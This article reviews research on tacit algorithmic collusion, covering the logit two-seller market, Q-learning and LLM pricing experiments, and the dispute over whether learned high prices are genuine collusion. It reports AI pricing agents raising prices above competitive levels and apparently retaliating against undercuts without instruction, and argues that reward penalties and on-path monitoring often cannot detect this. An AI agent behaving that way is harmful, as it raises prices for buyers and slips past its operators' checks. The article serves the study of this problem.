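# Tacit algorithmic collusion and the limits of reward penalties

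## Learning agents, competitive prices and tacit collusion

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level through how they respond to one another, without any agreement or communication. One claim about learning programs that set prices is that tacit collusion is a property of how the agents interact, so a developer cannot write a penalty for it into any single agent's reward. If so, a firm could train its pricing or trading agent against every kind of misconduct it can describe without affecting tacit collusion.

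The worry that pricing algorithms will tacitly collude is fairly recent, though the economics behind it is old. Firms have been handing pricing over to software that learns by trial and error. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed in simulation that such programs can settle on high prices without being instructed to.

Here, an agent is a program that acts repeatedly and receives a score, called the reward, each time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. For example, a crude policy is to charge a penny less than the rival charged yesterday. A pricing agent's reward is mainly profit, but a developer can add other terms, each a number computed at every step from what that agent observes and does. A penalty is a negative reward term meant to discourage something.

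A penalty does not deter an agent when the penalized action gains more than the penalty takes away. If a seller loses 5 points from its score whenever it charges more than 20, a well-trained program will still charge more than 20 on the days when doing so earns an extra 6. A hard constraint removes prices above 20 from the agent's options, so it cannot choose them however profitable they would be.

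The claim depends on the phrase "what that agent observes and does" in the definition of a reward term. A seller can often observe its rivals' prices, so a penalty may depend on them. For example, the penalty in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) grows with how differently a seller prices after its rival has defected. Whether such a penalty affects the conduct in question has to be tested in a market where "competitive" has an exact meaning.

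### A market with two sellers

The usual test market comes from Calvano and colleagues, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reuse it with the same numbers. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Each product has quality 2 and costs 1 to make. In every round both sellers name a price at the same moment, and each buyer takes one product or the other or goes without. Seller 1's share of the buyers is

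q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing, an option whose value the model sets at 0 (and e⁰ = 1). The 0.25 measures how different the products are in buyers' eyes. Shrink it towards zero and the products become perfect substitutes, so that the slightest undercut takes every customer.

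The competitive price is the one at which neither seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, which is the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Finding it takes one line of calculus. A seller that raises its price slightly earns the increase on its whole share q, but it loses its margin p − 1 on the buyers who leave, and under logit demand they leave at the rate q(1 − q)/0.25. The gain and the loss balance when

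p − 1 = 0.25 / (1 − q).

With both sellers at 1.473, each serves 47.1 per cent of buyers, which is consistent with a markup of 0.25/0.529 = 0.473. Each earns about 0.223 a round. The competitive price is well above cost because the products differ, and a seller with its own loyal buyers can charge a margin without its rival's cooperation.

The monopoly price maximises the two sellers' joint profit. If both raise their prices together, neither loses buyers to the other, and they lose only the buyers who decide to buy nothing. The condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/s, where s is the share of buyers who buy nothing. At a price of 1.925, s is 27.03 per cent, and 0.25/0.2703 is 0.925, which matches p − 1. Each seller now earns about 0.337, roughly 50 per cent more than at the competitive price. Buyers are worse off because the price is higher and because fewer of them buy. At the competitive price,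 fewer than 6 per cent bought nothing.

Two yardsticks place any outcome between these poles. The collusion index uses prices and the profit gain uses profits:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

Both measures are 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, but they can differ considerably in between. If both sellers charge 1.70, the collusion index is 0.50, while each seller earns about 0.304, a profit gain of 0.71. Profit rises steeply as prices first increase above the competitive level and flattens out near the monopoly level, so the first half of the price rise produces most of the extra profit. A profit gain of 0.7 in one experiment and a collusion index of 0.5 in another may therefore describe the same prices.

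Neither yardstick measures collusion in the economist's sense, despite the first one's name. They measure how high prices and profits are.

### How the sellers learn

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each seller runs Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run values with one entry for every combination of situation and action. The sellers choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, and a situation is the pair of prices charged in the previous round. The table therefore has 225 situations with 15 actions each, or 3,375 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total profit a seller will collect if it charges that price in that situation and does the best it can afterwards. Later profits count for less in this total. A unit of profit t rounds ahead is worth δᵗ now, where δ is the discount factor, set at 0.95 in the experiment.

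After each round the program updates one entry, the one for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, s′ is the next situation, and "max" is the highest entry available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose both sellers charged something close to 1.925 last round, and one of them now tries 1.66. Its entry for that move stands at 6.00. The undercut earns 0.412 in the round, a good deal more than the 0.337 it would have had by staying put. But the best entry in the situation that follows is only 5.50, perhaps because low prices have tended to come next. With α = 0.15 the new value is

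0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.412 + 0.95 × 5.50) = 5.10 + 0.15 × 5.637 = 5.946.

The estimate for undercutting therefore falls, even though undercutting earned a high profit in that round. If the best entry in the next situation had been 6.50, the same profit would have raised the estimate to about 6.09. Nothing in the rule refers to rivals, retaliation or collusion. The rival's reaction affects the seller's later choices only through the profits the seller earns and the values it attaches to the situations that follow.

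An entry changes only when the program tries that price in that situation, so the program has to experiment. Usually, it charges a random price with probability ε and otherwise the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues start with purely random choices and let ε shrink towards zero over the rounds.

Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, given enough of the right kind of exploration. The proof does not cover two sellers who learn at once, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues note that nothing guarantees in advance that the pair will settle on stable strategies, or that either seller will end up with a best response to the other. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out, and they can use the older theory of repeated games to decide what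 to look for.

### What can hold a high price up

When a rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a seller's most profitable price for that round is about 1.66, which makes it puzzling that any seller keeps to the monopoly price. The 1.66 comes from solving the same balance condition as before with the rival's price held fixed.

| Own price | Rival's price | Own share of buyers | Own profit | Rival's profit |
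|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.622 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The undercutter gains about 0.074, and its rival ends up worse off than under ordinary competition. Sellers could not sustain the monopoly price if the market opened for only one round, or for any fixed number of rounds with a known end. In the last round both would charge 1.473 regardless of earlier prices, so keeping the price high in the second-to-last round would bring no later reward. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

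When no round is known to be the last, the rival can respond to an undercut, and the prospect of that response can outweigh the 0.074 gain from undercutting. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as firms using strategies that embody a reward-punishment scheme. Under such a scheme, a firm that keeps to the high price can expect high prices from the others in future, and a firm that undercuts can expect low ones. He likens the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces, so keeping to it must be in each firm's own interest at every moment.

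The simplest such scheme goes back to Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. In a trigger strategy, a seller charges the high price as long as everyone always has, and after any departure it charges the competitive price for good. Whether this deters an undercut is a matter of adding up. A seller that stays at 1.925 earns 0.337 in every round, which is worth 0.337/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every round after that, worth 0.412 + δ · 0.223/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when

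δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223),

which comes to about 0.39 with unrounded profits. Calvano and colleagues give "about 40 percent" for the same threshold. At their discount factor of 0.95 the comparison is lopsided: staying is worth about 6.75 and undercutting about 4.65.

The textbook threshold is higher. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), derives it for two sellers of an identical product. A seller that undercuts by a penny captures the whole market and doubles its profit, but the price war that follows wipes out all profit. Earning half the collusive profit in every period is worth at least as much as earning all of it once when δ is at least 1/2. With n sellers, each earns only 1/n of the collusive profit, and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.75 for four. In the logit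 market, punishment is milder because competitive sellers still earn 0.223, but undercutting is also much less tempting because it raises profit by 22 per cent instead of doubling it. The second effect is larger, so the threshold is lower.

Product differentiation also allows two sellers to sustain some collusive prices but not others, whereas in the textbook case they can sustain either all of them or none. Two sellers who aim only for a price of 1.60 would each earn 0.272, and the best undercut would raise that by barely 0.005. Trigger strategies can sustain this price once δ exceeds roughly 0.10, so even very impatient sellers can collude a little.

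How demanding is 0.39? Ivaldi and colleagues translate discount factors into interest rates by δ = 1/(1 + R), where R is the rate per round. On that reading a threshold of 0.39 means collusion fails only if the interest rate tops 150 per cent between one price change and the next. For sellers that reprice daily or hourly, patience is hardly going to be the obstacle. (In a learning program the discount factor is in any case a setting that the developer picks.)

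### Credible punishment, and too many equilibria

A threat deters only if carrying it out makes sense when the time comes. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' after every possible history, including histories that should never happen. Friedman's trigger easily meets this requirement because once both sellers charge the punishment price of 1.473, neither gains by changing its price.

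Harsher punishments are harder to sustain because a price war below the competitive level also hurts the punisher, who may prefer to skip it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe the infinite regress this could create, in which those who fail to punish must themselves be punished, as must those who fail to punish them, and so on.

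*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) describes simple penal codes, which consist of one path of play that everyone is supposed to follow and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs alone from the current path, even if it is a punishment path, play switches to the start of that player's own punishment path. The code is an equilibrium when, at every point on every path, no player could gain more by departing once than it would lose from the switch to its punishment path.

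Even one round of punishment can be enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose that in the two-seller market at δ = 0.95, both sellers respond to an undercut by charging 1.473 for one round and then return to 1.925. The undercutter gains 0.074 now but loses 0.115 in the next round, a loss worth 0.109 today.

For a Q-learner, this forgiving scheme differs only slightly from Friedman's unforgiving one. If a policy can depend only on last round's pair of prices, Friedman's trigger becomes "charge 1.925 if both of us just did, otherwise 1.473". The forgiving version also charges 1.925 after a round in which both charged 1.473. When the two prices are rounded to the nearest on the grid, the policies differ in one of 225 situations, and that entry determines whether a single slip costs the pair the extra profit from collusion for one round or permanently.

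High prices can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can nearly every other outcome, which makes prediction difficult. The folk theorem concerns each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the two-seller market this is about 0.204 a round, because the worst a rival can do on the price grid is to charge 1.43. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game, any feasible combination of average payoffs above these minimums can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The monopoly outcome qualifies, as do repeated competition and many unequal splits in between. With more than two players, the result needs an extra technical condition.

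Ivaldi and colleagues concede that the theory therefore does little to predict whether a given industry will coordinate on a collusive equilibrium, or on which one. This was always somewhat reassuring when managers set prices, because it is hard for people to settle on one high price among many without talking. The theory did not show whether learning programs would also find this hard.

### High prices that are something else

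In express collusion, the familiar cartel, competitors communicate, exchange assurances and settle on a price. Their pricing may be no different from that of firms colluding tacitly, because a cartel also needs rewards and punishments to make its members keep their word. The two kinds differ in how the firms reach their mutual understanding, and competition law distinguishes them largely on that basis, through its notion of an agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues note that tacit collusion need not be "collusion" in the legal sense, and think "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

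Prices can also be high, or move together, without any scheme. Harrington's example is a price floor that firms have lobbied the government to impose. A legal minimum of 1.70 in the two-seller market would produce a collusion index of 0.50 and a substantial profit gain, even though neither seller would be responding to the other's conduct.

Shared costs are the more common case. Suppose the cost of making each product rises from 1 to 1.10. The competitive price then rises from 1.473 to about 1.563, and both sellers move to it, perhaps on the same day, because each is doing the best it can for itself in a single round. An investigator who saw the prices rise together but missed the cost increase would compute a collusion index of 0.20, although the index is 0 when calculated with the new competitive price.

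Looking for punishments may not reveal collusion, because agents never have to carry out the punishments in a reward-punishment scheme that works. What happens when all agents follow their policies is called on path, and what would happen after one departs from its policy is called off path. The punishments that make the scheme collusive are off path.

If both sellers in one pair use Friedman's trigger, and both sellers in another pair charge 1.925 regardless of what the other does, all four will charge 1.925 in every round and the two pairs will earn the same profits. The second pair, however, has no scheme. Either of its members could earn 0.412 a round by always charging 1.66, but neither has discovered this. Any penalty computed only from the prices actually charged would be the same for both pairs.

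Real markets provide a little more evidence than this, because sellers do not always see each other's prices clearly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that when a seller can only infer an undercut from its own poor sales, a bad week can set off a price war even though nobody has cheated. The punishment then appears in the price record. Where prices are public, as they are on many online marketplaces, this evidence is mostly missing. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that on-path behaviour alone cannot identify the mechanism behind a high price.

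Simulations let experimenters examine sellers' pricing strategies directly, which competition authorities usually can't do. The experimenter can look up in both sellers' tables what each would charge in all 225 situations, including those that never arise, or can force one seller to cut its price for a round and observe how the other responds.

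## Experiments in which pricing agents raise prices without communicating

In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each seller's reward was its own profit in the round, with no term for the rival's profit, price levels or coordination. Even so, by the end of training the two sellers almost always charged more than the competitive price of 1.473, but rarely as much as the monopoly price of 1.925.

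### Training two Q-learners

In round t, each seller charged a random price with probability

ε = e^(−βt),

so a larger β ends the experimenting sooner. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 values of β, none above 2 × 10⁻⁵, with 100 learning rates α between 0.025 and 0.25, and ran 1,000 separate sessions for each combination. Most of their closer analysis uses α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that setting a seller still picks a random price 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. Random choices alone take it to each of the 3,375 entries in its table about 20 times.

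A session ended once both policies had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row, meaning that the price with the highest entry had not changed in any of the 225 situations. A session would also end at a billion rounds, but nearly all stabilised long before that, after about 400,000 rounds when the sellers explored little and several million when they explored a lot.

The average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations, and 0.85 at the setting Calvano and colleagues studied most closely. Two sellers would achieve a gain of 0.85 if both charged about 1.77, where the collusion index is only 0.65. The sellers settled on one common price in 28 per cent of sessions and on two different prices in 37 per cent. In the rest, prices cycled, usually every two rounds.

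### Incentive checks

High profits could mean that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment under conditions in which collusion should be impossible or irrational. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot respond to an undercut, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the price grid alone would produce. The grid does not contain the competitive price of 1.473, and if both sellers settle on the next price up, about 1.51, the profit gain is already close to 0.12. Impatient sellers also priced more competitively. With a discount factor of 0.35, just under the 0.39 required for a trigger strategy to sustain collusion, the profit gain fell to 0.16. It rose a little when the discount factor fell further, which theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect this happened because the discount factor also changes how fast the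 programs absorb new information.

They also checked whether each seller's final policy was a best response to the other's. This is easy once learning has stopped, because the rival's policy is then fixed and the true value of every entry can be calculated exactly. On path, both sellers were playing a best response in about half of the sessions, and the average seller gave up only 0.2 per cent of its attainable profit. Off path, the policies were less exact and almost never formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium, although the average loss over all 225 situations was below 2 per cent.

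### Forcing one seller to undercut

The most informative test was to force one seller to cut its price for a single round without changing the rival's policy. When both sellers have settled on 1.78, the most common outcome among sessions with a single common price, each earns about 0.32 a round.

In the first round the experimenter makes one seller charge 1.58. The rival sets its price at the same time, so it still charges 1.78, and the undercutter's profit rises to about 0.35. In the second round both sellers follow their learned policies. The rival cuts its price by 13 per cent on average, to about 1.54, while the undercutter lowers its own to about 1.55 and earns roughly 0.25. The undercutter has therefore gained 0.03 in the first round and lost 0.07 in the second. Prices then climb back, and in most cases the episode ends after five to seven rounds.

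Over the whole episode, the undercutter loses an average of 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profits. Calvano and colleagues tried every possible size of cut from every settled price, and more than 95 per cent of the cuts were unprofitable.

Sellers' responses to small price cuts look more like punishment than like prices drifting back to a resting point after a disturbance. If one seller drops from 1.78 to only 1.74, the rival replies with about 1.54, and the first seller goes down to about 1.55. Both prices fall much further than the original cut, which is hard to explain as a simple return to rest. Across the learning settings, the size of the rival's price cut also correlated with the profit gain, with a coefficient of 0.76. Later critics dispute that these price cuts are punishment.

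The sellers never learned Friedman's trigger strategy, in which a single undercut ends high prices permanently. Sellers that experiment are constantly undercutting each other by accident, so a pair using this strategy would soon be stuck at low prices. With the policies the sellers did learn, the pair returned to its usual prices from all 225 situations in 92 per cent of sessions, including situations in which both sellers had departed from those prices.

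### More sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market one feature at a time.

| Change to the two-seller market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost halved to 0.50 | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost reduced to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Small random changes in demand | 0.80 |
| Larger random changes in demand | 0.70 |
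| 100 prices to choose from instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Some of the fall in profit gain with three sellers comes from the learning method. A third seller enlarges each table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, but the amount of exploration stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the profit gain rose back to about 0.75. In older laboratory studies, groups of three human sellers rarely colluded and groups of four almost never did, although some newer studies found that people did about as well as the programs.

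The programs mostly managed to coordinate when their costs were unequal, although this should be harder because the sellers have to settle both how high to set prices and who gets the larger share. The gain went disproportionately to the seller with the higher cost. That division does not maximise joint profit, which would require the lower-cost seller to expand, and it accounts for much of the fall in the table.

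Entry and exit weakened collusion the most. The entering seller stayed in the market for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time, and the others had to learn separate policies for when it was present and when it was absent. Fewer than 10 per cent of these sessions ended in an equilibrium. Punishments for undercutting were mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. A better-trained seller could therefore have profited by departing from some of the high prices in these sessions.

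### Taking turns, and faster learners

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learners set prices in turn rather than simultaneously. Each seller's price stayed fixed while the other chose, and each seller considered only the rival's current price. When the sellers had few prices to choose from, they could reach collusive equilibria with steady prices. As the number of available prices grew, they more often ended in asymmetric price cycles, with an average price still above the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes these cycles as rotating demand between the two sellers. An investigator looking for two sellers charging the same steady high price would miss this pattern. The result is also somewhat weaker evidence about simultaneous pricing than it looks. Being committed to a price for a while may itself help sellers coordinate,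 and software can usually reprice at will.

Q-learning is slow because it updates one table entry at a time. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so what a seller learns about a price of 1.70 also changes its estimate for 1.74. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that such agents learn collusive strategies faster than Q-learners and start raising prices as soon as they are allowed to, but only in a subset of runs. In an earlier experiment described in the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), network-based sellers also colluded sooner than Q-learners but ended with lower average profits. When a network-based seller competed against a Q-learner, it exploited the Q-learner instead of colluding with it. This matters for real markets because rivals may not use equally capable software.

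Ordinary Q-learning can also produce nearly competitive prices. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that sellers do not collude if they keep experimenting at a high enough rate, and that other results depend on details of the method, such as whether a seller updates its estimates only for the price it charged or for all the prices it could have charged. The outcome therefore depends on settings that a developer chooses for each seller separately, even though the reward is the same.

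### Sellers that follow written instructions

A large language model can set prices without any training in the market. Its developer has already trained it on text and on human judgements of its answers, and the firm instructs it to maximise profit. The firm does not use profit as a reward to train the model further.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such agents into the same two-seller market. They chose GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, because it did best among the models they tried at finding the right price for a seller with no competitor. A run lasted 300 rounds. In each round the model received the following:

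- its instructions, which made long-run profit the top priority;
- the cost of the product and a ceiling on sensible prices;
- both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, with its own sales and profits;
- the plans and insights it had written down in the previous round, which served as its memory.

In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, each pricing agent explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and named a price. The researchers did not reveal the demand formula or say that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not mention retaliation or keeping prices up.

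Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to explore different pricing strategies. The first repeated that it should avoid actions "which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky experiments and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first. There they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Sellers given the first version also had the information about lower prices, since they consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more.

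A merchant could easily write either version in good faith. Asking the model for reassurance would not help much, since GPT-4, when asked directly, answered that it would not help its user collude.

To find out why the sellers avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early round, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.925. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the written plans seem to affect the price. But the effect is small, and the original sellers seldom wrote about price wars, a phrase found in 239 of their 88,419 sentences.

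The evidence that these sellers punish each other is weaker than it is for the Q-learners. Fish and colleagues measured how each price followed the competitor's previous one. Under the first set of instructions, a price cut of 0.20 was associated with a cut of about 0.02 by the competitor in the next round, and under the second, with a cut of less than 0.005. Calvano and colleagues' sellers answered a forced cut of the same size with a cut of more than 0.20. The two measurements are not quite comparable, because Fish and colleagues used ordinary price movements while Calvano and colleagues forced a seller to cut its price. Still, a response of 0.02 would hardly make undercutting unprofitable, even though it persists for several rounds.

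GPT-4 is now an old model, but in the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the findings hold with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They report that the findings also hold when demand is noisy or unequal and when the two sellers use different pricing agents.

### Markets with different language models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied different models in a four-seller version of the market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers were the cheapest versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek, all with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. They received a shortened form of the instructions that had produced the higher prices for Fish and colleagues. Lee ran eleven combinations of sellers, each 20 times for 200 rounds, and measured the last 50. A run counts as settled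 if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds. Lee describes the profit gain as a share of the "monopoly rent".

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
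| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Four GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because prices in most of their runs drifted far above the monopoly price and drove buyers away. Without the prices, the profit figure in the GPT row would look like a sign of fierce competition. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where prices stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller charged in its first round.

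Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee attributes the variation among mixed markets to Gemini, which starts with high prices and stops lowering them early, so markets containing it tend to settle at higher prices. This pattern is plausible, but most of the individual comparisons are unreliable with 20 runs each. The market with one seller of each kind shows the clearest reduction in profits relative to its uniform counterparts, but even that result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons on only one of Lee's two tests.

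Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model". That seems too strong, because the DeepSeek sellers' profit gain depended on which models they competed against. They reached 0.24 among themselves, but 0.87 in a market with two Gemini sellers. Someone testing DeepSeek only against copies of itself would have called it fairly competitive. The Gemini sellers in the mixed market reached only 0.59, because they kept their price at 1.85 on average while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and took more of the buyers.

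After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that a rival had newly undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller did so 18 per cent of the time. Many of these undercuts were only a cent or two, so there was often not much to punish. Still, Harrington's definition of collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, so it is doubtful that all these high prices qualify. Some may persist simply because the models stop adjusting their prices.

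### From simulated markets to real ones

Training length is the most obvious difference between the Q-learning experiments and real markets. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 rounds on average. That would take 97 years for sellers that repriced every hour, and about a year and seven months for sellers that repriced every minute. Profits begin to rise well before learning ends, so firms would see some benefit sooner. But *Artificial Collusion*, a detailed analysis of how Q-learning works, concludes that the programs learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. A firm could train its program in a simulator beforehand, but the coordination it learns there transfers poorly to a competitor it hasn't trained with. Language models avoid the long training altogether, and Lee's Claude markets settled within 10 to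 15 rounds.

It is also unclear how far results from Q-learning experiments apply to the software that firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in actual pricing.

None of these experiments goes beyond four sellers, and Q-learners' profits were already lower with three sellers than with two. A marketplace with twenty sellers of the same phone case may behave quite differently. Simulating such a market with Q-learners would be difficult because the table grows quickly with each additional seller.

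Demand was also almost always stationary. Calvano and colleagues varied it at random, but each change lasted one round and affected all sellers alike. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs or demand that its rivals cannot see. Under those conditions, a firm might cut its price to take customers or because it found a cheaper supplier, and a seller that punished every cut would often punish cuts that were not attempts to take customers. Whether learning programs could keep prices high in such a market is an open question.

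## Whether the learned high prices are collusion or a failure to learn

Calvano and colleagues concluded that their sellers kept prices high because each had learned that its rival would retaliate against a price cut. Their critics think that the sellers could have earned more by undercutting but never learned this. The two sides disagree about what the sellers would do if one of them departed from its usual price, and about what the word "collusion" should cover.

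### Three definitions applied to one experiment

The loosest definition counts any learned supra-competitive price as collusion. Harrington's definition requires a reward-punishment scheme. A third standard requires each seller's policy to be a best response to the other's.

*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, contains an experiment small enough to apply all three. Two Q-learners choose between only two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. There are four possible situations, which allow 16 policies and 256 pairs of policies, so the authors could check every pair. (With 15 prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.)

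At a discount factor of 0.95, three pairs of policies are equilibria once the sellers have stopped experimenting: both always charge 1.473, both use Friedman's trigger, or both use the trigger's forgiving version, which returns to 1.925 after one round of joint punishment. Game theorists call the forgiving version win-stay, lose-shift, and *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learners in another simplified market also learned it.

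Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations:

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
| Both sellers charge 1.925 | about 75% of rounds by the end |
| Each policy is a best response to the other | about 47% of simulations |
| Each policy is a best response and punishes undercutting | about 43% of simulations |

Many of the high prices therefore came from pairs in which at least one seller had a better policy available.

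The outcome standard also depends on which prices the experimenter allows. Den Boer and colleagues point out that most of Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices are above the competitive level. Two sellers that learned nothing and picked from these prices at random would charge 1.70 on average and each earn about 0.280 a round, a profit gain of 0.50. If the available prices were spread evenly around the competitive price of 1.473, random sellers would earn 22 per cent less than competitive ones.

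Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of policies that passes the forced-undercut test without being an equilibrium. Both sellers charge 1.925 as long as both did so in the previous round. If the first seller cuts to 1.473, both charge 1.473 in the next round and then return to 1.925. The first seller gains 0.030 from the cut but loses 0.115 a round later, so the cut is unprofitable. But if the second seller cuts, the first stays at 1.925. The second seller could therefore earn 0.368 in every round instead of 0.337, so staying at the high price is a mistake. Forcing each seller in turn to cut would reveal that this pair is not an equilibrium, but with 15 prices there are far more possible departures, including ones that last several rounds.

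### High prices where punishment is impossible

Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023). They call high prices genuine collusion when sellers avoid undercutting because they expect retaliation, and spurious when sellers are just missing a chance to earn more. To tell the two apart, they used a market where sellers offer identical products that cost 1 each to make and buyers pay up to 2. The cheaper seller gets every buyer. The lowest available price above cost is about 1.07, so sellers without memory must be making a mistake if they charge much more.

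The result depended on how the sellers explored. When they explored at random, as in the original experiment, sellers without memory almost always settled on a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it. Sellers with memory also priced competitively when they were impatient. With a high enough discount factor, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits and punished forced price cuts.

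The other way of exploring is optimistic initialisation, in which every entry in the table starts above any value the seller could obtain. Each price the seller tries yields less than its entry, so the entry falls and the seller moves on to another price. The search stops once the entries match the profits the seller observes. Sellers that explored this way ended with high prices even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, and they did not punish undercutting.

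Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had earlier found such high prices, and found that changing the update rule could remove them. Suppose two sellers without memory have stopped experimenting at a price of 1.50, where they split the buyers and earn 0.25 each. A price of 1.41 would take the whole market and earn 0.41. But if a seller last tried 1.41 when its rival was charging less, its table may list that price's value as only 0.10. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the price it has just charged, so it never corrects this entry. A seller using what Asker and co-authors call synchronous updating also calculates what its other prices would have earned. With a learning rate of 0.3, it raises the entry for 1.41 to 0.19 after one round and 0.26 after two, and then it undercuts.

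The reward is the seller's own profit under both updating rules. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that synchronous updating alone brought prices down to the competitive level among the impatient sellers Asker and co-authors studied. But synchronous updating requires the seller to know enough about demand to calculate the profits it would have earned at other prices, and *Genuine or spurious?* reports that genuine collusion still emerged under this rule where the market made it feasible.

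Banchio and Mantegazza, whose analysis the same paper summarises, explain how two learners can sustain each other's mistakes. They studied sellers without memory that choose between cooperating (a high price) and defecting (a low price). Such sellers should learn to defect. But a seller updates only the value of the action it has just taken, and the value of defecting changes faster than the value of cooperating. Because both sellers learn from the same rounds, their estimates can move together until the two actions look equally good, and the sellers then alternate between them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say the correlation between the estimates sustains this pattern without any threat. Either more random exploration or neutral starting values breaks the correlation.

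*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) also lists low exploration and updating only the chosen action as conditions for spurious collusion. The third condition concerns how often the sellers happen to choose the same action.

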